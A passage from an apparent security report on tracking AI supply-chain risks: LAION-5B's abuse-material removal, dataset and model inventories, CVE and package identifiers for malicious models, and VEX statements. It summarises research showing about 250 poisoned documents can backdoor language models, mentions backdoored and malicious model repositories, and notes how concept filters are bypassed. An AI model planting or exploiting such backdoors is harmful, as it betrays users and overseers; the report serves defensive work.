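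On August 30, 2024, LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, with 5,526,641,167 entries. LAION (2024) had removed 2,236 links that matched hashes from Stanford and from child-protection organizations in Britain and Canada, including the 1,008 links that Thiel had reported. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but that limit covers only material those organizations already knew about.

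### What happened to the models

The best-known model trained on this data is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway released in 2022. Thiel's report recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Even so, Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until August 29, 2024. People had downloaded it more than six million times in the month before, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

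ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. A responder who read only that explanation would have had no reason to connect the removal with LAION-5B.

The model also remained on Civitai, another hub, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on. Other accounts have since uploaded copies to Hugging Face. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* for one copy describes it as a mirror of the deprecated repository but misspells Runway's account name as `ruwnayml`. A search of model cards for the original repository's full name would therefore miss this copy. Another account describes its copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, as an archival re-upload.

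Some models trained on LAION-5B were probably not trained on abuse material, although IEEE Spectrum states that all of them were, because many developers used only part of the dataset. A random sample of one million entries would have about a 68% chance of containing none of the 2,236 links. Developers rarely pick at random, however. LAION found that almost all the matches were among entries its software had scored above 0.95 out of 1 for unsafe content, so a subset that left those entries out would probably contain few or no matches. A responder can make this argument only if someone recorded how the developer chose the subset.

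### Subsets and similar names

LAION-5B has three parts: `laion2B-en` for English descriptions, `laion2B-multi` for other languages, and `laion1B-nolang` for text whose language the software could not identify. Thiel's hashes matched entries in all three. A company that used only the English part was therefore affected, but its inventory might list only `laion2B-en`, which a search for "LAION-5B" would miss. A third *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on Hugging Face mentions LAION-5B in one paragraph and "LAION-2B(en)" in another, so whether a search finds the model could depend on which name someone copied into the inventory.

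The same search would also produce false alarms, because "Re-LAION-5B" contains "LAION-5B". The team needs a list of affected names and has to exclude the cleaned versions.

Hashes work less well for datasets than for model files, since developers may drop rows or save the list in another format, which changes the hash. A subset's hash doesn't identify the larger dataset, so the inventory has to list the parent dataset separately.

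### Links that lead to different images

LAION distributed only links and text, so each developer had to download the images from thousands of websites. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that such a dataset is hard to clean or stop because no central body hosts the data.

Two developers whose lists are identical, with the same hash, can also have different images. Suppose one downloaded the images in late 2022 and the other in early 2024. Some of the abuse material would have disappeared from the web in between, so the first developer might have images that the second never received.

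Attackers can also exploit changing content to poison the dataset. Someone who takes over a website on the list can replace its images, and anyone who downloads them afterwards gets the replacements. The list stays the same, so checking its hash would not reveal the change.

A hash for each image solves much of this problem. LAION computed such hashes in early 2023 because of a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on dataset poisoning. It later used them to search for abuse material without opening any links. Developers can use the same hashes to reject images that have changed since 2023, although this also rejects harmless photographs that a website has resized.

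In the earlier example, an online retailer trained some of its own image models. If it had used part of an invented link dataset called `open-pairs`, a useful inventory entry for the training data might look like this:

```json
{ "type": "data", "name": "product-scenes", "version": "2023-04",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7d20be9" }],
  "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
    { "type": "data", "name": "open-pairs-english", "version": "1.0",
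      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e4c81f3" }] } ] },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "retailer:downloaded",
      "value": "2023-03-06 to 2023-03-19" },
    { "name": "retailer:selection",
      "value": "furniture and kitchen captions; unsafe score below 0.5" },
    { "name": "retailer:manifest",
      "value": "datasets/product-scenes-manifest.csv" }
  ] }
```

The manifest is a file with one row per image, and each row gives the image's link and the hash of the image as the retailer downloaded it. The first hash in the entry is the manifest's own, and the second identifies the original list of links. The retailer should compute the image hashes before it resizes or crops the images, because the hashes of edited copies would not match anyone else's.

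### A model contains no dataset file

A model's weights do not contain the training images as files, so the responder has nothing to search for without a record connecting the model to a dataset.

A model can sometimes reproduce an image that appeared many times in its training data, and researchers have used this to show that particular images were in the data. Kale and colleagues point out that testing for abuse material this way would mean prompting the model to generate it, which is illegal in the United States. A model's failure to reproduce an image is also weak evidence that the image was absent from the training data, since models do not memorize most of their training images.

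The responder therefore depends on the developer's documentation. If a supplier withholds its training data, the team can record "unknown" and ask the supplier, but it should not treat the empty field as evidence that the model was not trained on LAION-5B.

### Continued use of retracted datasets

Earlier datasets had also stayed in circulation after they were withdrawn. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied 946 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people or their derivatives. The creators of two of the datasets, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, had taken them down in April 2019 after criticism that the datasets used people's images without consent.

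In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, researchers still used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times in 2020, and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. All but one of the 73 uses were of derivatives, mostly DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images adapted for recognizing the same person across cameras. The study found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC, so a responder who checked only whether the original was still available would have badly underestimated its use.

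Peng and colleagues found 20 GitHub repositories that still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M after Microsoft removed the dataset. Microsoft said it removed the dataset because a research challenge was over. Like Runway's explanation for removing Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gave users little reason to stop using what had been removed.

Datasets were poorly identified, which made all of this harder to measure. None of the 38 datasets that the researchers examined for citation practices had a stable identifier, and five had no name. In 42 of 446 cases, they could not work out which dataset a paper meant. These figures are several years old and cover academic papers, so they do not show how often companies used retracted datasets in products.

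Retracted scientific papers can end up in training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. It estimates that the collection contained about 12,229 of them, or roughly one in three, and 48% of those in health and biology. The first check of the matching method failed, but a larger one found that 145 of 150 matches were correct. Retracting a paper is different from withdrawing a dataset, but an inventory that listed only "peS2o" would not show whether the collection included a particular retracted paper.

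### Why a tiny share can still matter

The 2,236 links made up about 0.000038% of LAION-5B. If data has been deliberately poisoned, it would be a mistake for a company to ignore even a share that small.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how many malicious documents an attacker needs to backdoor a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100.

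The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, but worked about equally well in both. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The number of bad entries that went into training should therefore matter much more to a responder than their percentage. Suppose an advisory reports 250 poisoned documents in a public dataset. A company that trained on the whole dataset has all 250, however much other data it added. One that used a random tenth has about 25, well below the 100 that failed in the experiment. A responder would therefore have reason to examine the first company's model sooner, though a different backdoor might need fewer documents.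 The inventory can support this decision only if it records which subset was used.

The result doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished product, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and more complicated behaviors may need more examples.

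The number can't be applied directly to LAION-5B either, because the experiments used text and nobody had designed the abuse images in it to teach a model a trigger. According to Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, those images likely had some influence on what models produced, but not necessarily a drastic one. Another reason to withdraw the models is the harm to the children in the images, which does not depend on how much the images changed a model's output.

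### Replacing, retraining, filtering and testing

A company that finds an affected model can respond in several ways, and each requires different information about the dataset.

| Response | Dataset fields the team needs |
|---|---|
| Replace the model | Names, versions and parent datasets for both the old model and its replacement |
| Retrain it | Location of the saved data, link and hash for each item, selection rule, preparation steps |
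| Filter the dataset | Link and original hash for each item |
| Test the model | Subset used, number of affected items, and what they could have taught the model |

For a company that runs someone else's model, replacing the model is usually the most realistic choice. The team also has to check the new model's training data, or it could end up replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one of its many derivatives. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion 1.5 and released the later versions, told IEEE Spectrum that it had trained those later versions on filtered data. To assess that statement, a customer would need to know the dataset's version and the filtering method.

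Kale and colleagues describe retraining from scratch without the harmful data as the gold standard, but it can be prohibitively expensive. A deployer would also have to persuade the original developer to do it. The developer needs the saved images, since downloading them again from the links could produce a different dataset. In *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, a security company's advice to a US military office, Brown, Travers and Khlaaf recommend recording the raw data and every later transformation. They warn that an AI BOM cannot capture the order in which training data is fed to a model, and that an attacker could manipulate that order.

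"Unlearning" is a cheaper alternative in which developers adjust a trained model to remove what it learned about a subject. Kale and colleagues argue that current methods are not good enough for abuse material because their guarantees are only probabilistic and carefully chosen prompts can bring the unwanted output back.

A company that still has a dataset derived from LAION-5B can filter it by comparing its links with those in Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version, and deleting every entry that is missing there. LAION considers this safe because the few thousand suspect links are hidden among tens of millions of harmless ones that it also removed. A company that kept the images but not the links cannot filter its dataset this way.

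Cleaning the dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. Even if every abusive image is removed, a new model trained on the cleaned dataset may still be able to produce such images, because image generators can combine things they learned separately. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested a broader filter that removes all pictures of children, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse material. Detection tools could not find every child, and users could still generate the test image with only a few more attempts. The study concluded that current filters give limited protection when the developer keeps the weights private and none when anyone can download them, because users can then fine-tune the model to restore the missing concept.

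If a dataset contained a backdoor with a known trigger, the team could test the model with that trigger, as with BadSeek. Developers cannot test for abuse material directly, so they test harmless substitutes or do not test at all.

WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes a method that researchers at MIT and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn developed to identify adapters specialized for abuse material. They feed random data into a model and measure how an adapter changes its internal calculations, without generating any images. In their tests, the method correctly identified every such adapter. A hub could use it to screen uploaded adapters, but it cannot show whether the base model was trained on LAION-5B.

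## CVE and other vulnerability identifiers for model files

The flaws in Diffusers, Transformers and PyTorch had CVE numbers, so a scanner could look them up. Responders had to copy the names and any available hashes of the fake OpenAI repository, the altered GGUF files and the withdrawn LAION-5B dataset from articles and notices, because these had no CVE numbers. Security companies disagree about whether model files should have them. The CVE program's current rules allow a number for some harmful models, but tools could match that number to an inventory only if the CVE record also identified the model in a form they recognize.

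### Who assigns a CVE

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organization that can assign CVE numbers. There were 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). They include software suppliers, open-source projects, security researchers and national response teams. Each has a defined scope, which for a supplier is usually its own products. MITRE runs the program and CISA pays for it.

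The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root decides whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability. If it does, the Root has 72 hours to get another CNA to assign the number. The published record needs a description, a public reference and at least one product that is or may be affected.

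The supplier of a malicious upload is the attacker, so someone else would have to assign the CVE. This need not be an obstacle, since the organization that finds the upload may itself be a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). HiddenLayer became a CNA in December 2023 (HiddenLayer, 2023), more than two years before it found the fake OpenAI repository, but it still published that advisory without a CVE.

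### Matching a CVE to an inventory

A CVE record can name its product in ordinary words, but a scanner needs an exact identifier. CNAs can add one in CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) format, according to the We Speak CVE podcast episode *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*. Many open-source databases use purls instead. To check an SBOM entry for `pkg:pypi/diffusers@0.37.1`, a tool finds the records for `diffusers` on PyPI and compares 0.37.1 with the affected versions in each. The lookup fails if the names differ, as happened with `pytorch` and `torch`.

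At an online forum on July 30, 2026, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat spoke about connecting a flaw in an open-source component to the products that contain it (CVE Program, 2026). Inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make this difficult, and weak data leads to false alarms that people have to sort out by hand. Olandt suggested putting the purl of the original source in the SBOM and searching vulnerability data directly for that purl.

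The forum did not cover models as products, but the problem Olandt described is at least as bad for models, since one of the timdedid files was available under four names on two sites. Participants supported more work on data standards but did not agree on wider changes to the program. Some said they were receiving ten or more times as many vulnerability reports as before, so CNAs may not welcome a new category of work.

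In its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* document, the CVE Program asks AI companies that report flaws to identify each product by its repository or download. Records that identify products this way would suit models well, although the pilot covers flaws that AI companies find in other people's products.

### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

In NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the chipmaker's security staff sort most proposed CVEs for models into three categories:

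- **Application or framework flaws**, such as insecure handling of user sessions. These can have CVEs, but the CVE belongs to the software around the model.
- **Supply-chain problems**, such as tampered weights, poisoned datasets and compromised repositories. NVIDIA would leave these to supply-chain security measures.
- **Statistical behavior**, such as memorized training data, bias and errors on inputs designed to mislead the model. NVIDIA does not consider these vulnerabilities under the CVE definition, and expects application developers to design around them.

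NVIDIA then proposes two tests. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended job of producing outputs from inputs, in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific to this model, so that a CVE would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

It compares these cases to SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a database through a badly written application. The database works as designed, and the developer has to fix the application. Similarly, someone who copies a model by sending it millions of queries is exploiting a service that allows unlimited queries. Almost any model is open to that attack, so a separate CVE for each model would give users nothing to act on.

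NVIDIA makes one exception, for backdoors that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. The resulting weights are a specific file that people can track, and they "may warrant CVE-level tracking." Even then, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where the data came from and whether it is authentic.

The argument is convincing for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and copied models, but weaker for the supply-chain category. A company can use provenance checks and signatures to keep bad files out. After a disclosure, though, it needs to find the files that already got in, which requires knowing what to search for.

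NVIDIA also treats malicious code that runs during loading as a framework issue, because users can switch to a safer format. A company could use a CVE for a flaw in PyTorch's loader to decide when to upgrade PyTorch, but not to find out whether it had downloaded either of the two nullifAI models. The Mir2k files may not involve a framework flaw that could receive a CVE, because the loading software read them as intended. The harm came from a chat template and a program hidden after the weights.

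Those files would pass NVIDIA's second test, since the problem is specific to them and an identifier would help users remove them. The first test is harder to apply because the weights worked normally, so the result depends on whether "the model" means only the weights or everything in the file that users download. The broader meaning is more useful to a responder because an inventory has to cover the whole file.

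### The case for a shared identifier

Keller writes in *No CVE, no problem?*, an article for the security company Zafran, that without a common registry, findings are scattered across blogs and individual advisories, and suppliers use different labels for the same problem. Security teams then cannot easily tell whether two reports describe the same issue. Scanners also have no common identifier to look for, so companies can miss a component they have.

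At least four publications described the same five repositories from the November GGUF attack, but only one used the hash of the copy on Ollama to match it to the other copies. A responder had to read several articles, one of them in German, to assemble a complete list.

With a shared identifier, researchers could add to a single record, and tools could repeat the search whenever that record changed. Under the CVE rules, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should update a record when important information changes. In May, an automated tool using such a record could have picked up the six repositories that HiddenLayer added to its advisory.

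*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, also argues that the CVE Program has historically covered vulnerabilities but not malicious components, which leaves out backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It calls for a catalog and identifiers for AI risks, connected to the CVE system because security teams already use it.

Zafran and Palo Alto Networks both sell products that would benefit from better vulnerability data, but the report's earlier cases support their main point. The workload is a more serious objection. Mir2k created 14 repositories in one day, and an AI agent's campaign used 13. CNAs could fall behind if they wrote a separate record for each repository, especially if a person had to check every one. One record per campaign would be more manageable, provided it listed all the repositories in machine-readable form.

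NVIDIA's objection that CVEs are for fixable weaknesses is less convincing. Under the CVE rules, CNAs should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. For a malicious model, the remedy is usually to delete it and deal with any harm it caused.

### What the CVE rules allow

The CVE Program prohibits CVEs for "general purpose deliberately malicious code." But a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign one to a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, for example by adding a backdoor. CNAs must not base the decision solely on a product's use of AI, and they should assign a CVE if they cannot reach a clear decision.

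A CVE ID would probably best fit an attack on a genuine publisher. If someone broke into example-lab's account and replaced `base-7b` with a backdoored version, example-lab's product would have become malicious. The case for the Mir2k files is less clear, because they worked as models but came from an account that its owner apparently set up for the attack. Open-OSS/privacy-filter was a password stealer under a borrowed name, so the prohibition on malicious code probably applies.

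BadSeek is close to the exception NVIDIA describes, but it could not have a CVE because the rules exclude vulnerabilities built deliberately for education or research. LAION-5B also seems to fall outside the definition because its abuse material, though a grave problem, did not affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of anyone's system. A CNA should not assign a CVE number to a private model such as the insurer's claims adapter, which has never been publicly available.

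Palo Alto Networks therefore overstates the restriction if it means the rules exclude every backdoored model. Still, the word "may" lets CNAs decline, so two of them could treat similar models differently.

The CVE rules require a single CVE when several products share vulnerable code. If CNAs treated weights like code, one CVE could cover a backdoored base model and every fine-tune or merge that kept the backdoor. The rules also let a CNA list a product as "unknown" until someone has investigated it, which would suit a fine-tune that is known to come from the backdoored base but may no longer have a working backdoor. But no rule requires a CNA to find all the descendants, so a company would still need its own lineage records.

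The program formed an AI working group in August 2024 to provide more specific guidance. According to Keller, the group initially distinguished between prompt injections, in which text that a model reads contains an attacker's instructions, by their effect. One that only gets past a filter should generally not have a CVE, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions can. On October 1, 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed the group's draft playbook for organizations that release AI products. The group thought most problems were in applications rather than models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members wanted clearer criteria for assigning CVEs and had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

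### AI-related CVEs so far

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The study used a group of AI agents to sort them. One agent proposed a category and another criticized the choice. The study then compared the attacks on AI behavior with a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency. The percentages are from the study, and the approximate numbers are derived from them.

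| Category | Share of CVEs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks on AI behavior, which the study calls "Adversarial AI" | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related CVEs | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two thirds of the AI-related CVEs were therefore problems that an SBOM can already help with. This does not necessarily support NVIDIA, because the study could count only problems that had received CVEs. If CNAs generally refuse CVEs for malicious models, or researchers do not request them, those models would be missing from the data however common they were. Several categories in the NIST taxonomy had few entries, and Maugeri calls for more detailed CVE records and for future studies to read the full advisories as well.

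A CVE for an attack on AI behavior can name an ordinary product, so the 670 CVEs in the second category do not identify 670 models either. An early example is CVE-2019-20634, which concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, an email filter. An attacker could build a copy of the product's model from its responses, a technique called model extraction, and use the copy to find ways past the spam filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that, as of September 2022, its authors knew of no other entry in the US National Vulnerability Database that discussed a vulnerability in a machine-learning model.

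A responder would look for that CVE by searching for the email product. It does not identify a checkpoint, so it is not a precedent for tracking downloaded models. HiddenLayer's advisory and Malspark's scan are closer to what a responder needs because both identify particular repositories and files, but neither provided a shared identifier that tools could match.

### OpenAI's policy and other suppliers

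Suppliers often get the first chance to assign a CVE, so their policies affect which vulnerabilities get one. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVEs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users have to fix themselves, but not to problems on its own servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks, false statements by a model and other safety problems, which OpenAI asks people to report separately.

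This is reasonable for patching, because customers cannot patch OpenAI's servers. But if a server flaw exposed customer data, a company might want to find every application that had used the service at the time. It would have to start from OpenAI's notice and the service entries in its own AI BOMs. OpenAI's decision is not necessarily final, since the CVE rules provide a tag for flaws in hosted services and let a Root review a public vulnerability after a supplier has refused to assign it a CVE number.

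The policy does not mention model weights, though OpenAI distributes some, including the real Privacy Filter. It is therefore unclear whether an altered copy in OpenAI's own repository would count as a vulnerability in "software that we distribute." The fake Privacy Filter would not have been OpenAI's product either way.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognized AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to do so. Many companies that build applications on models had only general policies that did not address AI security.

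Suppliers may also have reasons not to look for vulnerabilities or disclose them. Several participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* thought companies had a strong incentive not to disclose AI vulnerabilities because they attracted so much attention. A supplier's lack of model-related CVEs is therefore weak evidence that its models have no vulnerabilities.

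### Package URLs for models

A purl can identify the model that a vulnerability affects, but it does not describe the vulnerability. The format became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *ECMA 427*. Package URL's *PURL TYPES* defines the type for Hugging Face models, which the insurer's sample record uses.

Account and repository names are case sensitive, so a search for `mir2k` should not match `Mir2k`. The commit hash must be lowercase. The version is optional, according to Package URL's *purl spec documentation*. An advisory can omit it when a whole repository is malicious, but an inventory should include it so responders can tell revisions apart.

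A company that copies models to an internal server can keep the original identifier and add a `repository_url` qualifier with the server's address. The account, name and commit would still match an advisory if the search tool ignored the different location.

A repository may contain the same model in several formats, and the format can matter, as it did for the PyTorch flaw CVE-2025-32434. A GitHub user pointed out that the Hugging Face package URL type has no field for the format and proposed adding one. A file path after the `#` can distinguish the formats, but only if the advisory and the inventory both include it.

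Other purl types cover models that a company manages itself. MLflow, a widely used tool for tracking models, has a purl type with a version and optional identifiers for the model and the training run. The type for container registries uses a SHA-256 hash as the version, which identifies the contents directly. If someone moves a Hugging Face model into either system and records only the new purl, that purl does not identify the original repository. The official Hugging Face type is defined only for models, so it does not provide a standard identifier for a dataset such as LAION-5B.

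Some commercial tools use other formats. JFrog's *XRAY* documentation identifies Hugging Face models with the prefix `huggingface.ml://`. A company would have to translate these identifiers before comparing the results with the purls in its AI BOMs.

### OSV, GitHub and malicious-package feeds

Software developers have already found a way around the dispute over malicious code and CVEs. OpenSSF maintains a feed in which malicious packages on registries such as PyPI can receive identifiers beginning with MAL. The records use the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, so tools can process them much like ordinary vulnerabilities.

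The same approach could work for models, but the format does not yet support them properly. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026) requires each affected package to have a name and an "ecosystem," such as PyPI, from a fixed list. A copy of the list on docs.rs has 48 entries, including Linux distributions, programming-language registries and extensions for a code editor, but it does not include Hugging Face or any other model hub.

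A record for an invented malicious model might look like this:

```json
{ "schema_version": "1.7.5", "id": "MAL-2026-0000",
  "modified": "2026-11-27T12:00:00Z",
  "affected": [ {
    "package": {
      "ecosystem": "Hugging Face",
      "name": "example-uploader/base-7b-gguf",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-uploader/base-7b-gguf" },
    "versions": [ "a90c3f1", "d27b6e4" ]
  } ] }
```

The record is invalid because "Hugging Face" is not an accepted ecosystem, although a tool could match the purl to an AI BOM and then check whether the recorded revision was one of the two listed. The accepted ecosystems include `GIT`, and Hugging Face stores models in Git repositories, so a record could perhaps use `GIT` instead. But a tool that searches by ecosystem and package name might not find that record.

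If Hugging Face were added to the list, tools would still have trouble comparing versions. A tool can tell that Diffusers 0.37.1 is older than 0.38.0, but it cannot order two commit hashes without the repository's history. The OSV format requires a complete list of affected versions when ranges will not work. Outsiders may not know all the revisions of a repository that the hub has already removed, so the feed would also need a way to mark the entire repository as malicious.

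Several databases have this gap because they share the same format. OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* page lists GitHub's advisories, PyPI's advisories and the malicious-package feed among the format's users. The feed's instructions on GitHub require contributors to file each report by ecosystem and package name, which leaves no obvious place for a model repository.

GitHub's Advisory Database can hold an advisory without a supported ecosystem. In a GitHub discussion, a user described many unreviewed advisories about real vulnerabilities that the OSV format could not represent. A person could read such an advisory about a model, but a scanner would have no package data to compare with an AI BOM.

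Commercial feeds have appeared sooner. *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Jiang, 2025) introduced a service from the security company Socket that scans models for malware. Customers may learn about a malicious model quickly, but without common identifiers they would struggle to combine the results with those from another company's scanner.

### Databases for AI vulnerabilities

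*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a dedicated database with standard fields for problems in models, data and deployments, and severity scores designed for AI. It could include poisoned datasets, which fit poorly into the CVE system. But its records would help with an inventory search only if they included exact identifiers, and security tools would need to support another source.

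Keller describes the existing AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) as building a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development. Analysts can use a taxonomy to group similar incidents, but knowing that a model has a "backdoor" does not help a company find its copies of that model. Finding them also requires a record of the model's repository, revision or file hash.

Keller recommends that companies keep an internal register of AI problems that have no CVE until a common system exists. For the Mir2k models, the insurer could create one entry listing the account name, all known repositories, the bad revisions, the file hashes and links to each public report. This is extra work for every company, but it gives staff one number to use in tickets and one list to search again when more names are published.

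### Identifiers available today

| Type of disclosure | Shared vulnerability number | What a responder can search for |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in loading software, such as Diffusers | CVE, often with a GitHub or PyPA number | Package purl and version |
| Malicious model repository, such as Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Usually none | Purl without a revision, file hashes |
| Genuine model that an attacker has altered | CVE possible, at the CNA's discretion | Purl with revision, file hashes |
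| Deliberately backdoored weights | CVE possible, but not for research demonstrations | Purl with revision, file hashes, lineage |
| Withdrawn dataset, such as LAION-5B | Usually none | Dataset names, versions and parent datasets |
| Flaw in a hosted model service | CVE possible, but OpenAI generally does not assign one | Provider and service name |
| Jailbreak | Usually none | Model name and version, if the report gives them |

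## VEX statements for AI components

After a CVE matches an inventory entry, somebody has to work out whether the flaw matters in that product. Suppliers can publish the answer in a VEX statement, and companies can write statements about their own services. In the Diffusers example, the online retailer had four running services that used a vulnerable version but loaded only models it had trained itself. The retailer could use VEX statements to record why patching those four can wait.

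### The parts of a statement

CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) defines a statement as one status for one vulnerability in one or more products. The three Diffusers CVEs therefore need three statements, even though one upgrade fixes them all.

A VEX statement can identify a product by almost anything, including a purl, a file hash or a commit hash, so it can refer to a model as easily as a library. It can also name a subcomponent, which makes it possible to report that Diffusers is vulnerable but the product containing it is not.

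The vulnerability needs an identifier and a description. Authors should use a well-known identifier such as a CVE, but they may create their own.

Each statement also has a timestamp. In OpenVEX, a small format designed only for VEX, later statements override earlier ones. A document groups one or more statements and names their author, who should sign it digitally.

There are four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What the author must add |
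|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Users need to do nothing | A standard justification or a written explanation |
| Affected | Users should act | What to do |
| Fixed | These versions contain a fix | Nothing |
| Under investigation | The author does not know yet | Nothing, but an update should follow |

If a supplier has published no statement, the customer can't assume any of the four.

The five standard justifications explain why a product is not affected. The examples are adapted from CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022).

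| Justification | Example |
|---|---|
| `component_not_present` | The product contains no Java, so it cannot contain Log4j |
| `vulnerable_code_not_present` | The compiler removed the flawed function |
| `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | An old library ships with the product, but nothing calls it |
| `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | A fixed setting keeps user input away from the flawed function |
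| `inline_mitigations_already_exist` | The product cleans the user's input before the flawed code receives it |

A customer can often check the first justification by scanning the product. The last two depend on an expert's analysis of the code, and OpenVEX warns that both can be difficult to prove conclusively.

### OpenVEX, CSAF and CycloneDX

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a larger format for complete security advisories. OASIS (2025), which develops it, announced its approval as an international standard. For CSAF files used for VEX, OASIS's *CSAF v2.0* also requires a CVE or another ID for every vulnerability, an explanation for every unaffected product, and a remedy for every affected product, although the remedy can be "no fix planned".

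CycloneDX stores the same information in the vulnerabilities section of a bill of materials but uses its own labels. *CycloneDX::VulnerabilityAnalysis*, a programming library's documentation on crystaldoc.info, lists six states and nine justifications. The table shows the closest equivalents.

| OpenVEX | CSAF | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| `not_affected` | `known_not_affected` | `not_affected` or `false_positive` |
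| `affected` | `known_affected` | `exploitable` |
| `fixed` | `fixed` | `resolved` or `resolved_with_pedigree` |
| `under_investigation` | `under_investigation` | `in_triage` |

Translating a VEX statement between formats can lose information. Black Duck's *Vulnerability Triage*, the documentation for a scanning tool, maps `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` to CycloneDX's `requires_environment`. According to Checkmarx's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*, the CycloneDX label means an attack needs an environment that is not present. Someone who saw only that label would not learn that the original claim was about what an attacker can control, so the free-text explanation is worth keeping.

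A CycloneDX file can hold both the model inventory and the VEX statements, but OpenVEX recommends keeping VEX separate from the SBOM. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 practitioners from 10 US government agencies disagreed about whether to separate them. Those who wanted separate files pointed out that an SBOM stays the same once the software is built, while VEX data often changes daily.

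### A statement for an image service

Suppose one of the retailer's four services is called `scene-maker`. Its container image includes Diffusers 0.37.1. At startup it loads two models that the retailer trained, from an internal server, at commit hashes written in the source code. The security team writes this OpenVEX statement about CVE-2026-44827, in which custom code in a malicious repository could get past a safety check and run:

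```json
{
  "vulnerability": {
    "name": "CVE-2026-44827",
    "aliases": ["PYSEC-2026-41"]
  },
  "timestamp": "2026-07-29T14:00:00Z",
  "products": [
    { "@id": "pkg:oci/scene-maker@sha256:5e8b1c4",
      "subcomponents": [
        { "@id": "pkg:pypi/diffusers@0.37.1" }
      ] }
  ],
  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification":
    "vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary",
  "impact_statement":
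    "Loads only two internal models, at fixed commits. Users cannot choose a model or pipeline.",
  "status_notes":
    "Source code, model files and network rules reviewed 2026-07-29."
}
```

The document containing the statement would add the author's name, a document ID and a version number. The product's identifier includes a shortened hash of the container image, so the statement applies only to that build.

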